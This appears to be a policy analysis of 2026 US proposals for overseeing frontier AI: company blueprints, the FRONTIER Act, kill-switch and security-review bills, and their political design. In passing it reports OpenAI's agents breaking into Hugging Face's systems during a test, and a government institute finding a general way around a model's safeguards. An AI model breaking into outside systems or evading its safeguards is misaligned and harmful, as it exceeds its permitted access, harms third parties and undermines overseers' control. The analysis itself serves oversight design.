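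On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* gives the fullest account of Politico's findings. Under the draft, the government could block a model only when it threatened, foreseeably and imminently, to do over $1 billion in damage or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other federal department, agency or officer could halt its development, deployment or internal use.

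Reports of these terms differ slightly. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* puts the threshold at "at least 50" people and refers to an appellate court. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report, and Business Today both put it at more than 50 people and refer to the district court, which is a trial court.

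Anthropic told reporters that the draft bill represents the proposals in its framework. The bill follows the same outline, but its reported terms are narrower. The framework gives no figures for deaths or damage. It recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, and Business Today reports that the bill's wording mirrors that law. SB 53 uses its definition mainly to determine which risks a company must assess and report. The bill would use similar figures to determine when the government may stop a model, so a high threshold matters much more.

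The draft also sets a higher bar for blocking a model than Anthropic's framework does. Under the framework, a significant risk is enough for ordinary remedies, and an imminent one allows faster action, such as a temporary order that lapses unless a court upholds it. Under the draft, the government can't block a model at all unless the danger is imminent. A model that might help someone build a weapon in two years would probably not qualify. A company's failure to have its model evaluated apparently wouldn't qualify either, though the framework treats that as a reason to stop the company's next release.

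The draft also leaves automated research off the list of dangers that can justify a halt, and its rule against action by other agencies does not appear in the framework. The draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Anthropic had said that federal law could replace state law on roughly these subjects, but only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. A bill built from the framework's milder options seems to fail that condition. Anthropic could answer that the framework allows lawmakers to start with milder rules, though it doesn't say that states should give up their own rules in exchange.

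### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO), a private body funded by the industry. Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on its board, and a federal agency would supervise it and hold an ultimate veto. Google bases the proposal partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The FARO would set safety standards. Before releasing a materially new model, a company would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and tested the model properly.

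Industry funding would free the FARO from yearly appropriations, much as money from the Federal Reserve freed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but the companies it regulated would be the ones funding it. It is also unclear how binding its rules would be. Google compares the FARO to bodies that enforce binding rules on their members, but *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, by Google's president of global affairs (Walker, 2026), describes the audits as "voluntary".

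Microsoft's main statement is still a blueprint from 2023. According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), it calls for a new agency to license both advanced models and the data centres that train them, with outside testing as part of the licence. Companies would also give advance notice of large training runs. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, rejects review before release, arguing that the United States could lose its lead if releases were delayed by even a month. He would instead have companies give the government partly trained models and technical staff while training continues. He doesn't mention outside audits.

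Pielemeier and colleagues write that OpenAI has not addressed whether CAISI should be able to halt a release, but they worked from other OpenAI statements. In its June blueprint, OpenAI says plainly that CAISI should not have this power. The table compares the three companies with the most detailed plans.

| | OpenAI blueprint | Anthropic framework | Anthropic draft bill, as reported | Google paper |
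|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | CAISI | A government agency | Commerce Department | Industry-funded FARO under a federal agency |
| Who picks and pays evaluators | CAISI tests models itself; companies hire auditors | Companies hire them; pooled funding and random assignment are options | Companies may pay evaluators registered with Commerce | Companies hire auditors |
| Grounds for a halt | None | Any of four violations | Imminent danger above the threshold | None spelled out |
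| Who orders a halt | Nobody | The agency or a court | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Not spelled out |
| Role of courts | Not spelled out | Order the remedies or review them | Approve any halt in advance | Not spelled out |
| State law | Displaced on frontier risks | Displaced only by a strong federal law | Displaced on disclosure, audits and incidents | Federal government leads |

### Who supplies the evidence?

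McCubbins, Noll and Weingast expected an agency without its own sources of information to depend on the industry it regulates. OpenAI's plan mostly avoids this problem because CAISI would run its own tests, with help from security agencies and access to classified computers. CAISI would learn a great deal this way, but it would have no power to stop anything.

Under Anthropic's "cabined discretion", an agency might have good evidence but be unable to use it until a company or its evaluator reported a significant risk. CNA reports that under the draft bill, Commerce could go to court after determining the risk, but much of its evidence would probably come from evaluators paid by the companies. Those evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The draft bars any payment that depends on an evaluation's result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to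 be lenient. Anthropic's framework calls this risk "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

Under Google's proposal, auditors would see less. They would work from standard sets of documents, and the company could respond to their findings and plan corrections before they finished the report. The report would then go confidentially to the FARO. Google says this protects trade secrets and stops people from misusing information about security weaknesses. Confidentiality also removes the "fire alarm" that McCubbins and Schwartz described, since outside groups can't complain to Congress about findings they never see. Anthropic's framework is much more open. Evaluators would publish their reviews and say where they disagreed with the company, and they could criticise how it had treated them.

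Two California bills address who may audit an AI company. SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and sets rules for their independence and openness. OpenAI endorsed both in September, along with bills on child safety and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Lehane wrote that the company had previously declined to support some of the four and had changed its position after recent jumps in capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of the four that week.

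Anthropic proposes similar requirements in its framework, including proof that evaluators are independent and possibly a licence. But both Anthropic's draft and OpenAI's blueprint would let federal law displace state rules in this area. OpenAI says it would prefer federal standards for assessors because assessors need secure access to sensitive information. If the companies get the federal law they want, California's system for checking auditors could therefore be short-lived, even though they supported its purpose.

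### Who has to prove what?

A licence puts the burden of proof on the company, as the law on new drugs does, whereas Anthropic's draft bill puts it on the government, as the older law on chemicals did. The difference matters more because tests often don't give clear answers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint depend on methods that nobody has developed yet.

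Suppose companies finish 20 new models in a year. Tests show that 5 are safe and 1 is dangerous, and leave doubt about the other 14. Under a licence like Microsoft's, the companies could release 5. Under Anthropic's draft, they could release 19 if a judge agreed that the remaining model was dangerous and found the danger imminent. Under OpenAI's blueprint, they could lawfully release all 20, although the published findings might embarrass them into holding one back. Anthropic's framework falls between these. The agency could seek to stop the next release if doubt remained because a company had given its evaluator too little time or access, but it would have no grounds to act if doubt remained after a thorough evaluation.

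A company also benefits if its model stays in use during litigation. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from an advocacy group, would let the government intervene first when existing standards don't adequately address an imminent threat, with a prompt court review afterwards. Anthropic's draft requires a judge to act first. Congress faced the same choice over employers who contest a safety citation. A few days' delay may do little harm when the hazard is a worn guardrail, but if a model has escaped its developer's control, most of the damage may happen in those days. But a government that can act first can also shut down a harmless product for bad reasons, a risk Anthropic has some experience with.

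### Fear of the government

In February and March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the government's record for these actions as "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

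In June, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use its two newest models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export control law. The order effectively forced the models offline, and the government gave no official explanation at the time (Duncan, *Lawmakers demand answers*, 2026). Access returned on 1 July (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*).

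Anthropic therefore has a reason, unrelated to avoiding safety rules, to want a judge involved. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss the heads of most regulatory agencies at will, so a company that fears the White House gains little from a nominally independent agency, but a president can't dismiss a federal judge. The draft's other unusual rule, that only Commerce may ask for a halt, would stop a president from turning to another department if Commerce refused.

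These devices protect the company from the regulator but do very little to protect the regulator from politicians. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic proposes a fixed term or removal protection for the head of the agency, and OpenAI wants CAISI's director to report to a cabinet member. Under either plan, a president who wanted weak enforcement could get it by appointing someone who never asked for a halt. In Moe's theory, an agency's supporters worry about this, while its opponents ask for appeals and political control. On this point, the companies' designs look more like those of opponents, even though the companies are asking for the agency.

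### Self-interest or scarce expertise?

Many critics think the companies want a regulator that suits them. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that Anthropic's draft bill leaves out harms such as AI-powered fraud, concentrates power in one department and could stop states from passing stronger laws. It adds that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Truthout calls company payments to evaluators a conflict of interest. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that by reserving a special regulator for frontier models, Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

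The government would not be able to block a model that might kill only a few people, but companies would still have to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. Mother Jones goes too far when it writes that the government couldn't regulate such a model.

Anthropic calls its proposals "sensible policies". In response to the general charge, Lehane says that the rules would apply only to a handful of rich laboratories, not to start-ups, and that public standards would reduce the power of companies that now largely write their own. His first point has some force, since a rule that exempts small firms is a poor way to keep them out of the market, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the large firms would get a mild rule.

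Outside experts have judged the companies' proposals less harshly than headline writers have. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had done, according to CNA, though he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a frequent critic of OpenAI, was pleasantly surprised by the company's support for mandatory audits in Illinois.

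A shortage of experts could explain much of what looks self-serving in the companies' proposals. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chairman, claimed that nobody in government could get AI oversight right and said he would rather have companies set reasonable boundaries. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* criticises this view as self-regulation. The 2026 plans are more modest. Google argues that a private body could pay market salaries to attract people who understand the technology. OpenAI wants CAISI to have special freedom in hiring. Anthropic admits that a mature system of independent evaluators doesn't exist and suggests that a government office could eventually do the job instead.

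This explains why companies would want outside specialists to do the testing, and perhaps why Google wants industry people on the board. It doesn't explain why a company should choose or pay its own evaluator, because the same specialists could work for a common fund. It also doesn't explain confidential reports, a threshold of 50 casualties or the displacement of state law. Fear of arbitrary government explains the judge and the limit on other agencies, but not the payments.

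The companies may also be compromising in Moe's sense, by accepting a mild regulator now because they expect a harsher one later. The timing of OpenAI's request for mandatory rules fits this explanation. OpenAI made the request in September, two months after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and while lawmakers were already writing several bills. But sincere alarm about the same events would explain the request and its timing equally well.

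Political spending is also inconclusive evidence of what companies want from regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) compares that pledge with the $125 million that a rival group planned to spend on candidates who prefer lighter regulation. Anthropic's pledge suggests that it wants some rules, but it might want its own version of them.

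Better evidence would come from provisions that disadvantage the companies and require no extra experts, most clearly pooled funding and random assignment. If a shortage of experts is the real reason for company-paid evaluators, the companies should accept both provisions as soon as lawmakers offer them. They should also accept a law that moves evaluations to the government once it has enough trained staff, with a date or test for deciding when that is. Anthropic's framework is compatible with these ideas, but the reported draft has companies paying evaluators directly. The direct payment counts slightly against Anthropic, though the company may have written what it thought Congress would pass.

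Regulators could also test the effect of payment directly. They could assign some evaluators at random and pay them from a common fund, let companies choose and pay the rest, and compare how many serious problems each group found in similar models. If the groups found about the same number, the critics' main worry would look exaggerated.

Semafor reports that frontier laboratories and advocacy groups have been giving Senate staff comments on an unreleased safety bill. Few people have seen these comments, but they may be the most revealing documents available. If a company privately asks for weaker evaluators and higher thresholds than it does in its public plan, the critics are probably right about it. If it asks for more money and staff for the regulator, the shortage of experts becomes a much more believable explanation.

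## How would a governing coalition design an AGI oversight body?

Companies can lobby for the regulator they want, but legislators decide how to design it. Neither Moe nor the deck-stacking theorists wrote about a body to oversee artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, so anyone applying their theories to one has to infer the predictions. Those predictions also have to account for *Trump v. Slaughter*, after which Congress probably can't protect the head of such a body from dismissal. So a coalition that wants its policy to last needs rules that bind whoever holds the post.

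The most important rule may be the one that determines what happens when the body does nothing. If the law forbids the release of an advanced model until the body approves it, a president who leaves the body's posts empty blocks every release. Empty posts would let every model through if the law allowed release unless the body objected. Neglect has been an easy way to weaken agencies, as the workplace safety commission's empty seats show, so a coalition that wants strict oversight to outlast it should require approval before release. A hostile president could still appoint someone who approves everything, but that person would have to sign each approval and might have to defend it in court.

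### What each coalition would want

The designs in this table are inferences about what a coalition that wants oversight to work would probably choose or have to accept.

| | Secure majority | Majority expecting defeat | Bargain with opponents who hold a veto | Parliamentary majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | One head, whom the president can replace | A head with little discretion | A political appointee who shares power with other offices | A formally independent head |
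| Funding | Yearly budget | Automatic fees from companies | Small yearly budget | Budget or fees that ministers can change |
| Mandate | Broad | Specific duties and deadlines | Narrow, with high thresholds | Broad, with rules that ministers can update |
| Evaluators | Government staff | Several outside bodies that publish their findings | Private firms that companies choose | Government staff |
| Emergency powers | The head acts first | A judge must approve | High threshold and quick expiry | A minister acts first |
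| Court review | Light | Outsiders can sue to force action | Companies can sue to stop action | Ordinary review |

A majority that expects to keep Congress and the White House has little reason to burden its own agency. It would still worry about bureaucratic drift, because government testers would know far more than legislators about what a model can do. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast would expect the majority to demand regular reports from the agency and to give friendly groups a role in its procedures.

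A majority that expects to lose power would put less effort into choosing the oversight body's leader and more into limiting what a later leader can do. Directors of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could cut off its funding by requesting no money, so the law creating the new body should require companies to pay it without a request and specify what the money must be spent on. Outside evaluators who publish their findings could warn the public even if the body's head wanted to stay silent.

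Emergency powers are harder for this majority to design, because a successor might use them against it. Suppose the power to stop a model is worth 10 to the coalition when it governs but does it 20 of harm when its opponents do, since a president could use the power to punish companies that support the other side. Requiring a judge's approval slows the coalition's own use of the power, which cuts the benefit to 6, but it also cuts the harm to 3. The coalition should prefer the unrestrained power only if it expects to govern more than about 81% of the time, and no emergency power at all if it expects to govern less than a third of the time.

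When opponents can veto the bill, Moe's theory of compromise applies. The opponents would ask for high thresholds, appeals and quick expiry for any emergency order. They would also want an AI system's release to go ahead if the oversight body missed a deadline.

In a parliamentary country, the next majority could repeal elaborate safeguards, so a government's main reason to create an independent regulator would be to make a credible commitment to companies that the rules won't change after they invest. A finished data centre, like a finished water network, can't be moved, but a company can move its researchers or serve customers from abroad. Governments that want companies to build data centres would therefore have more reason to make the regulator independent than governments that only want access to the models. A government that mainly feared what its opponents would do in office could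 try to put the rules into European law or a treaty.

Britain's AI Security Institute has so far been closer to the flexible design. It tests models from inside a government department and has no power to block them. The law professor Stavros Gadinis reports in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that the institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a general way around the model's safeguards and published the result. This case fits the prediction about government evaluators but is weak evidence about insulation, because Britain may be waiting before it creates a regulator.

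### What Congress has drafted

American legislators have concentrated on today's most capable models, whether or not these lead to AGI. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have established CAISI, the federal testing office, in law. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office, the commerce secretary would choose CAISI's director, and CAISI would write voluntary standards.

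The draft also required the largest AI companies to undergo outside audits twice a year. In return, states would lose the power for three years to regulate how companies build AI models. Unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

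Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft, because a single bill could have gone to up to eight House committees. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that one committee approved the CAISI bill in June. The rules for advanced models became the FRONTIER Act, which went mainly to a different committee on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three original sponsors from each party.

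The FRONTIER Act gives most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write rules and license private assessors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, each very large developer would have to hire one of these assessors to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

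The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, so the secretary could stop a model for 135 days before making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. The FRONTIER Act gives the government more power in an emergency than Anthropic's draft bill, which requires a judge to act first.

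Most of this looks like a bargain between people who could each block the bill. Republicans held Congress and the presidency in July, but they needed Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Supporters of regulation got mandatory assessments and a power to halt models. The other side got high thresholds, orders that expire, and a default that allows release if nobody acts. States would also lose the power to impose new duties on developers in the areas the bill covers.

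The new office would be weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that one line in the bill's definitions creates the position of under secretary. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years for CAISI and let it pay experts more than ordinary civil servants. The July bill authorises no money for the office, even though the under secretary must write three sets of rules within 180 days.

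This weakness may come from the drafting, though Moe would suspect that opponents demanded it. According to the post, the bill also has broken cross-references, and its sponsors will probably add something about the office later. The bill never mentions CAISI, so the testers and the official who licenses assessors could end up in separate offices, somewhat like the researchers and rule-writers in workplace safety. Here the division seems to have come from splitting a bill between committees, a cause that neither Moe nor the deck-stacking theorists emphasize.

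The under secretary's appointment process is also ambiguous. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary alone, although Commerce's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation, according to the post. This gives the president's team more control, as opponents of an independent regulator would want. But supporters who remember how senators kept the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau without a director might also prefer to leave the Senate out.

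The bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and sue companies that break its main rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. This would suit a coalition that expects to lose power, because a president could tell the Justice Department to ignore violations but couldn't give that order to California's attorney general. The bill would also create fire alarms by publishing redacted audits and having Congress's auditors check each year whether the assessors are still independent of the industry.

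The alarms are incomplete. The summary does not mention any right for outside groups to sue if the secretary ignores an assessor's warning. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, notes that the FRONTIER Act also dropped the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. Employees could report a danger to the under secretary, but the act would not protect them if their company then fired them.

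### A standards board outside the White House

President Trump rejected calls for regulation in September 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes him as calling it a "hoax" that AI will take over and destroy the world. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". In a post that Gadinis quotes, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

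Moe expects presidents to want control, and this is an unusually direct claim to it. Trump's executive order of 2 June had already set up oversight that a president can run alone. It told agencies to create a voluntary system in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order rules out compulsory licensing. A later president could cancel the order without Congress.

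Gadinis thinks Trump's remark about guardrails should serve as a warning. He argues that after *Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, and that an AI agency would too. Three proposed bodies would each answer to an official whom the president can fire. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new cabinet agency, the Republican Senate leader John Thune wants an office that can block a model's release, and the Treasury wants an industry body that reports to one of its officials.

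He would build on the safety frameworks and tests that AI companies already have. He thinks they lack a common written standard and independent auditors to check that each company follows it. He takes his model from accounting. In 1973 professional bodies set up a private committee in London to write international accounting standards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later refused to recognise the standards unless the committee became more independent. In 2001 the committee was succeeded by a board with full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

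A coalition that expected to lose power should find such a board attractive, because a president couldn't dismiss it and several governments would share the veto over its members. Its standards could also take effect without the president's help. Most of the world adopted the international accounting standards even though the United States never did. Similarly, California or the European Union could require an AI standard even if the federal government refused.

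But the accounting board owes its independence partly to a government agency willing to push for it. By Gadinis's reasoning, that agency now answers to the president, who could use the agency's recognition of a similar AI board, or its share of the veto, to pressure that board. Reform also took 28 years. And a standards board can't stop a dangerous model, so some official would still need emergency powers. Gadinis's plan would protect the evaluators and the rules they apply, but not those emergency powers, which are the most dangerous.

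### The bills after the November election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If every member votes, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) quotes Trump as saying "I'll become Mr. Veto", though he added that the two sides would probably make deals at some point. A Democratic coalition will therefore be bargaining with an opposing president who can veto its bills until January 2029.

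None of the main bills on advanced AI had become law by the start of December. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible House vote in December. After the election, Trahan began rewriting the bill. An outline from 19 November would displace only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that no bill text had followed a week later. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also require audits when AI systems help to build their successors, and Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

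The rewriting fits Moe's theory of compromise, since the same sponsor asked for a stronger law once her party had won. The evidence is modest, because voters' alarm about AI might also have influenced her. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

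The Republicans' behaviour fits de Figueiredo's theory less well. Before the vote, they were expected to lose the House (Boston 25 News, *Election 2026*, 2026). The theory suggests that they should have hurried to lock in their own policy, perhaps by banning new state laws while they still controlled Congress. Instead, Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that legislators couldn't rush AI legislation. Republicans may have felt safe for two more years because Trump could veto bills. They also disagreed about what to lock in. When Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said he would keep regulating anyway (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

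Democrats now have to choose between a mild law that Trump would sign and waiting for a president who would sign a strong one. Suppose they value a mild law at 4 a year and a strong one at 10. A deal in 2027 is worth 24 over six years. Waiting is worth nothing for two years and then 40 if they win the presidency and keep Congress, so they should wait only if they put their chance of this above 60%. If they think the first two years matter twice as much, because AGI might arrive then, the deal is worth 32 and the cutoff rises to 80%. (This assumes that the mild law would get in the way of a strong one. If Democrats could simply strengthen it in 2029, they would have no reason to wait.)

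They may also avoid a separate fight by adding AI rules to a bill that Trump needs, such as one of the twelve annual spending bills that NPR says the parties will have to agree on. A rider on a spending bill can stop an agency, but a rider that lasts only a year is a poor way to create one.

### Rules that age within weeks

A detailed statute protects a policy only while its details still make sense. In the River Board example, a rigid board was worth 6 a year to the cities whoever governed, and a flexible one was worth an average of 5 a year if they governed half the time. Over four years, the flexible board is worth 20. If the rigid board loses a tenth of its value each year as circumstances change, it is worth about 20.6, so the cities should still choose it. If it loses half its value each year, it is worth only about 11.

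AI rules seem closer to the second case. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported, a month after the bill's introduction, that the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face had led one of the bill's sponsors to seek new language on containing AI models.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar problem. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Read literally, the bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it, which, as Broadband Breakfast points out, began inside such a test and involved an unreleased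 model.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an advanced model partly by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations that the under secretary can raise but not lower. Suppose a dangerous model takes twice the threshold to train today, and better methods halve the computing it needs each year. After one year, an equally dangerous model would need exactly the threshold amount. After two years, it would need only half that amount, and the act wouldn't apply to it. The ban on lowering the threshold protects small companies from a stricter official, but it also stops officials from adjusting the threshold as dangerous models take less computing to train.

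The bill handles its other technical rules better. The under secretary must review the requirements for company frameworks every year, and must revoke an assessor's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. This keeps the duties in the statute and puts the details where they are easier to update, but it also lets the under secretary change the policy by changing the details. When the technology changes faster, a coalition has to leave more decisions to an official whom the next president can choose.

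### Secrets and soldiers

National security concerns push oversight further towards the president. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His American AI Security Act, which he introduced with a Republican in November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations.

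The bill also lets the developer release the model if the government misses its deadline. A president could therefore undo a compulsory review by understaffing the reviewers, as with OpenAI's blueprint for CAISI.

Secrecy would make this hard to notice, because intelligence agencies keep most of their work from the outsiders who might raise an alarm. Trump's voluntary review system already has this problem. The government was running it confidentially, so advocacy groups wrote to him on 9 September asking him to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

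The Defense Department also has a committee whose remit includes AGI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* reproduces the provision that requires it to study how adversaries might use advanced AI, including AGI, and how to defend against that use. The committee must meet at least every three months, and the deputy defence secretary must report by 31 January 2027. If officials come to treat AGI mainly as a weapon, they may consider this committee better suited than a civilian regulator to make decisions about it.

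A body that only investigates might restore some outside scrutiny. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a proposed board that would find the causes of major cyber incidents, including AI-linked attacks, but could not regulate or punish. *Slaughter* left Congress room to protect the members of bodies that exercise no executive power, so this board might qualify. An AI oversight body designed the same way might therefore have the best legal protection but no power to stop a model.

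### Opponents nobody can name

A coalition that creates an AI body in 2027 can't be as sure whom to fear as Moe's environmentalists and unions were. Thune wants an office that can block models, while his fellow Republican, President Trump, rejects regulation. Each of the main bills has sponsors from both parties, and the loudest early criticism of Trahan's June draft came from her fellow Democrats. Even the administration has changed direction. When Trump signed his June order, the Democratic senator Mark Warner said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to Newsday.

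By Lavertu's reasoning, supporters of AI oversight should consider how likely it is that people who share their view will govern, whatever their party. If they can't estimate that chance, they can't use the models to decide how much to insulate the body. They also can't tell whether later governments will want a weaker body or a harsher one. A law that limits both how lenient and how strict an official can be would then be safer, but it would stop allies as well as opponents from responding to something new.

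The uncertainty could make agreement easier. Two parties that don't know which of them will favour strict rules in 2033 have similar reasons to want fair evaluators, public reports and a judge. This may explain some of the bipartisan support for the FRONTIER Act, though Saxena quotes a Democratic representative with a simpler explanation, which is that large developers and safety advocates already agree on disclosure and outside audits.

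### If controlling AGI helps a party stay in power

In De Figueiredo's model, each party's chance of winning an election is fixed. That assumption would be wrong if controlling AGI, or who may use it, helped the governing party persuade voters, watch its opponents or reward its supporters. The design of the oversight body would then affect the parties' chances of winning as well as depend on them.

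Suppose two evenly matched parties value each future term at 90% of the one before. In de Figueiredo's model, a flexible agency is worth 5.5 to the party in office, and an insulated one that keeps 75% of its value is worth 5.8, so that party would insulate. Now suppose that whoever controls a flexible AGI body wins the next election 90% of the time. By the same equations, the flexible body would be worth about 6.8 to the party in office and 3.2 to the party out of office. The governing party would then keep the body flexible. Its opponents would have more reason than before to want insulation but could not enact it.

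This could change if the parties design the body before a close election and it becomes powerful only afterwards, because neither party would know who will control it. The flexible body is then worth 5.0 to each of them and the insulated one about 5.6, so both should vote for insulation. A party that fears being shut out permanently should want insulation even more than these averages suggest. But legislators who act that early know least about the technology, and the details they write would have longer to go out of date.

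Insulation would also have to hold against an unusually powerful government. De Figueiredo assumes that a protected programme survives no matter who governs, and McNollgast rely on courts to enforce the original bargain after an election. A government that could use AGI to stay in office might also be able to ignore a judge or pressure the legislators who would have to defend the law. The theories explain why politicians constrain successors who still obey the law, so they offer little guidance about a government that may not have to.
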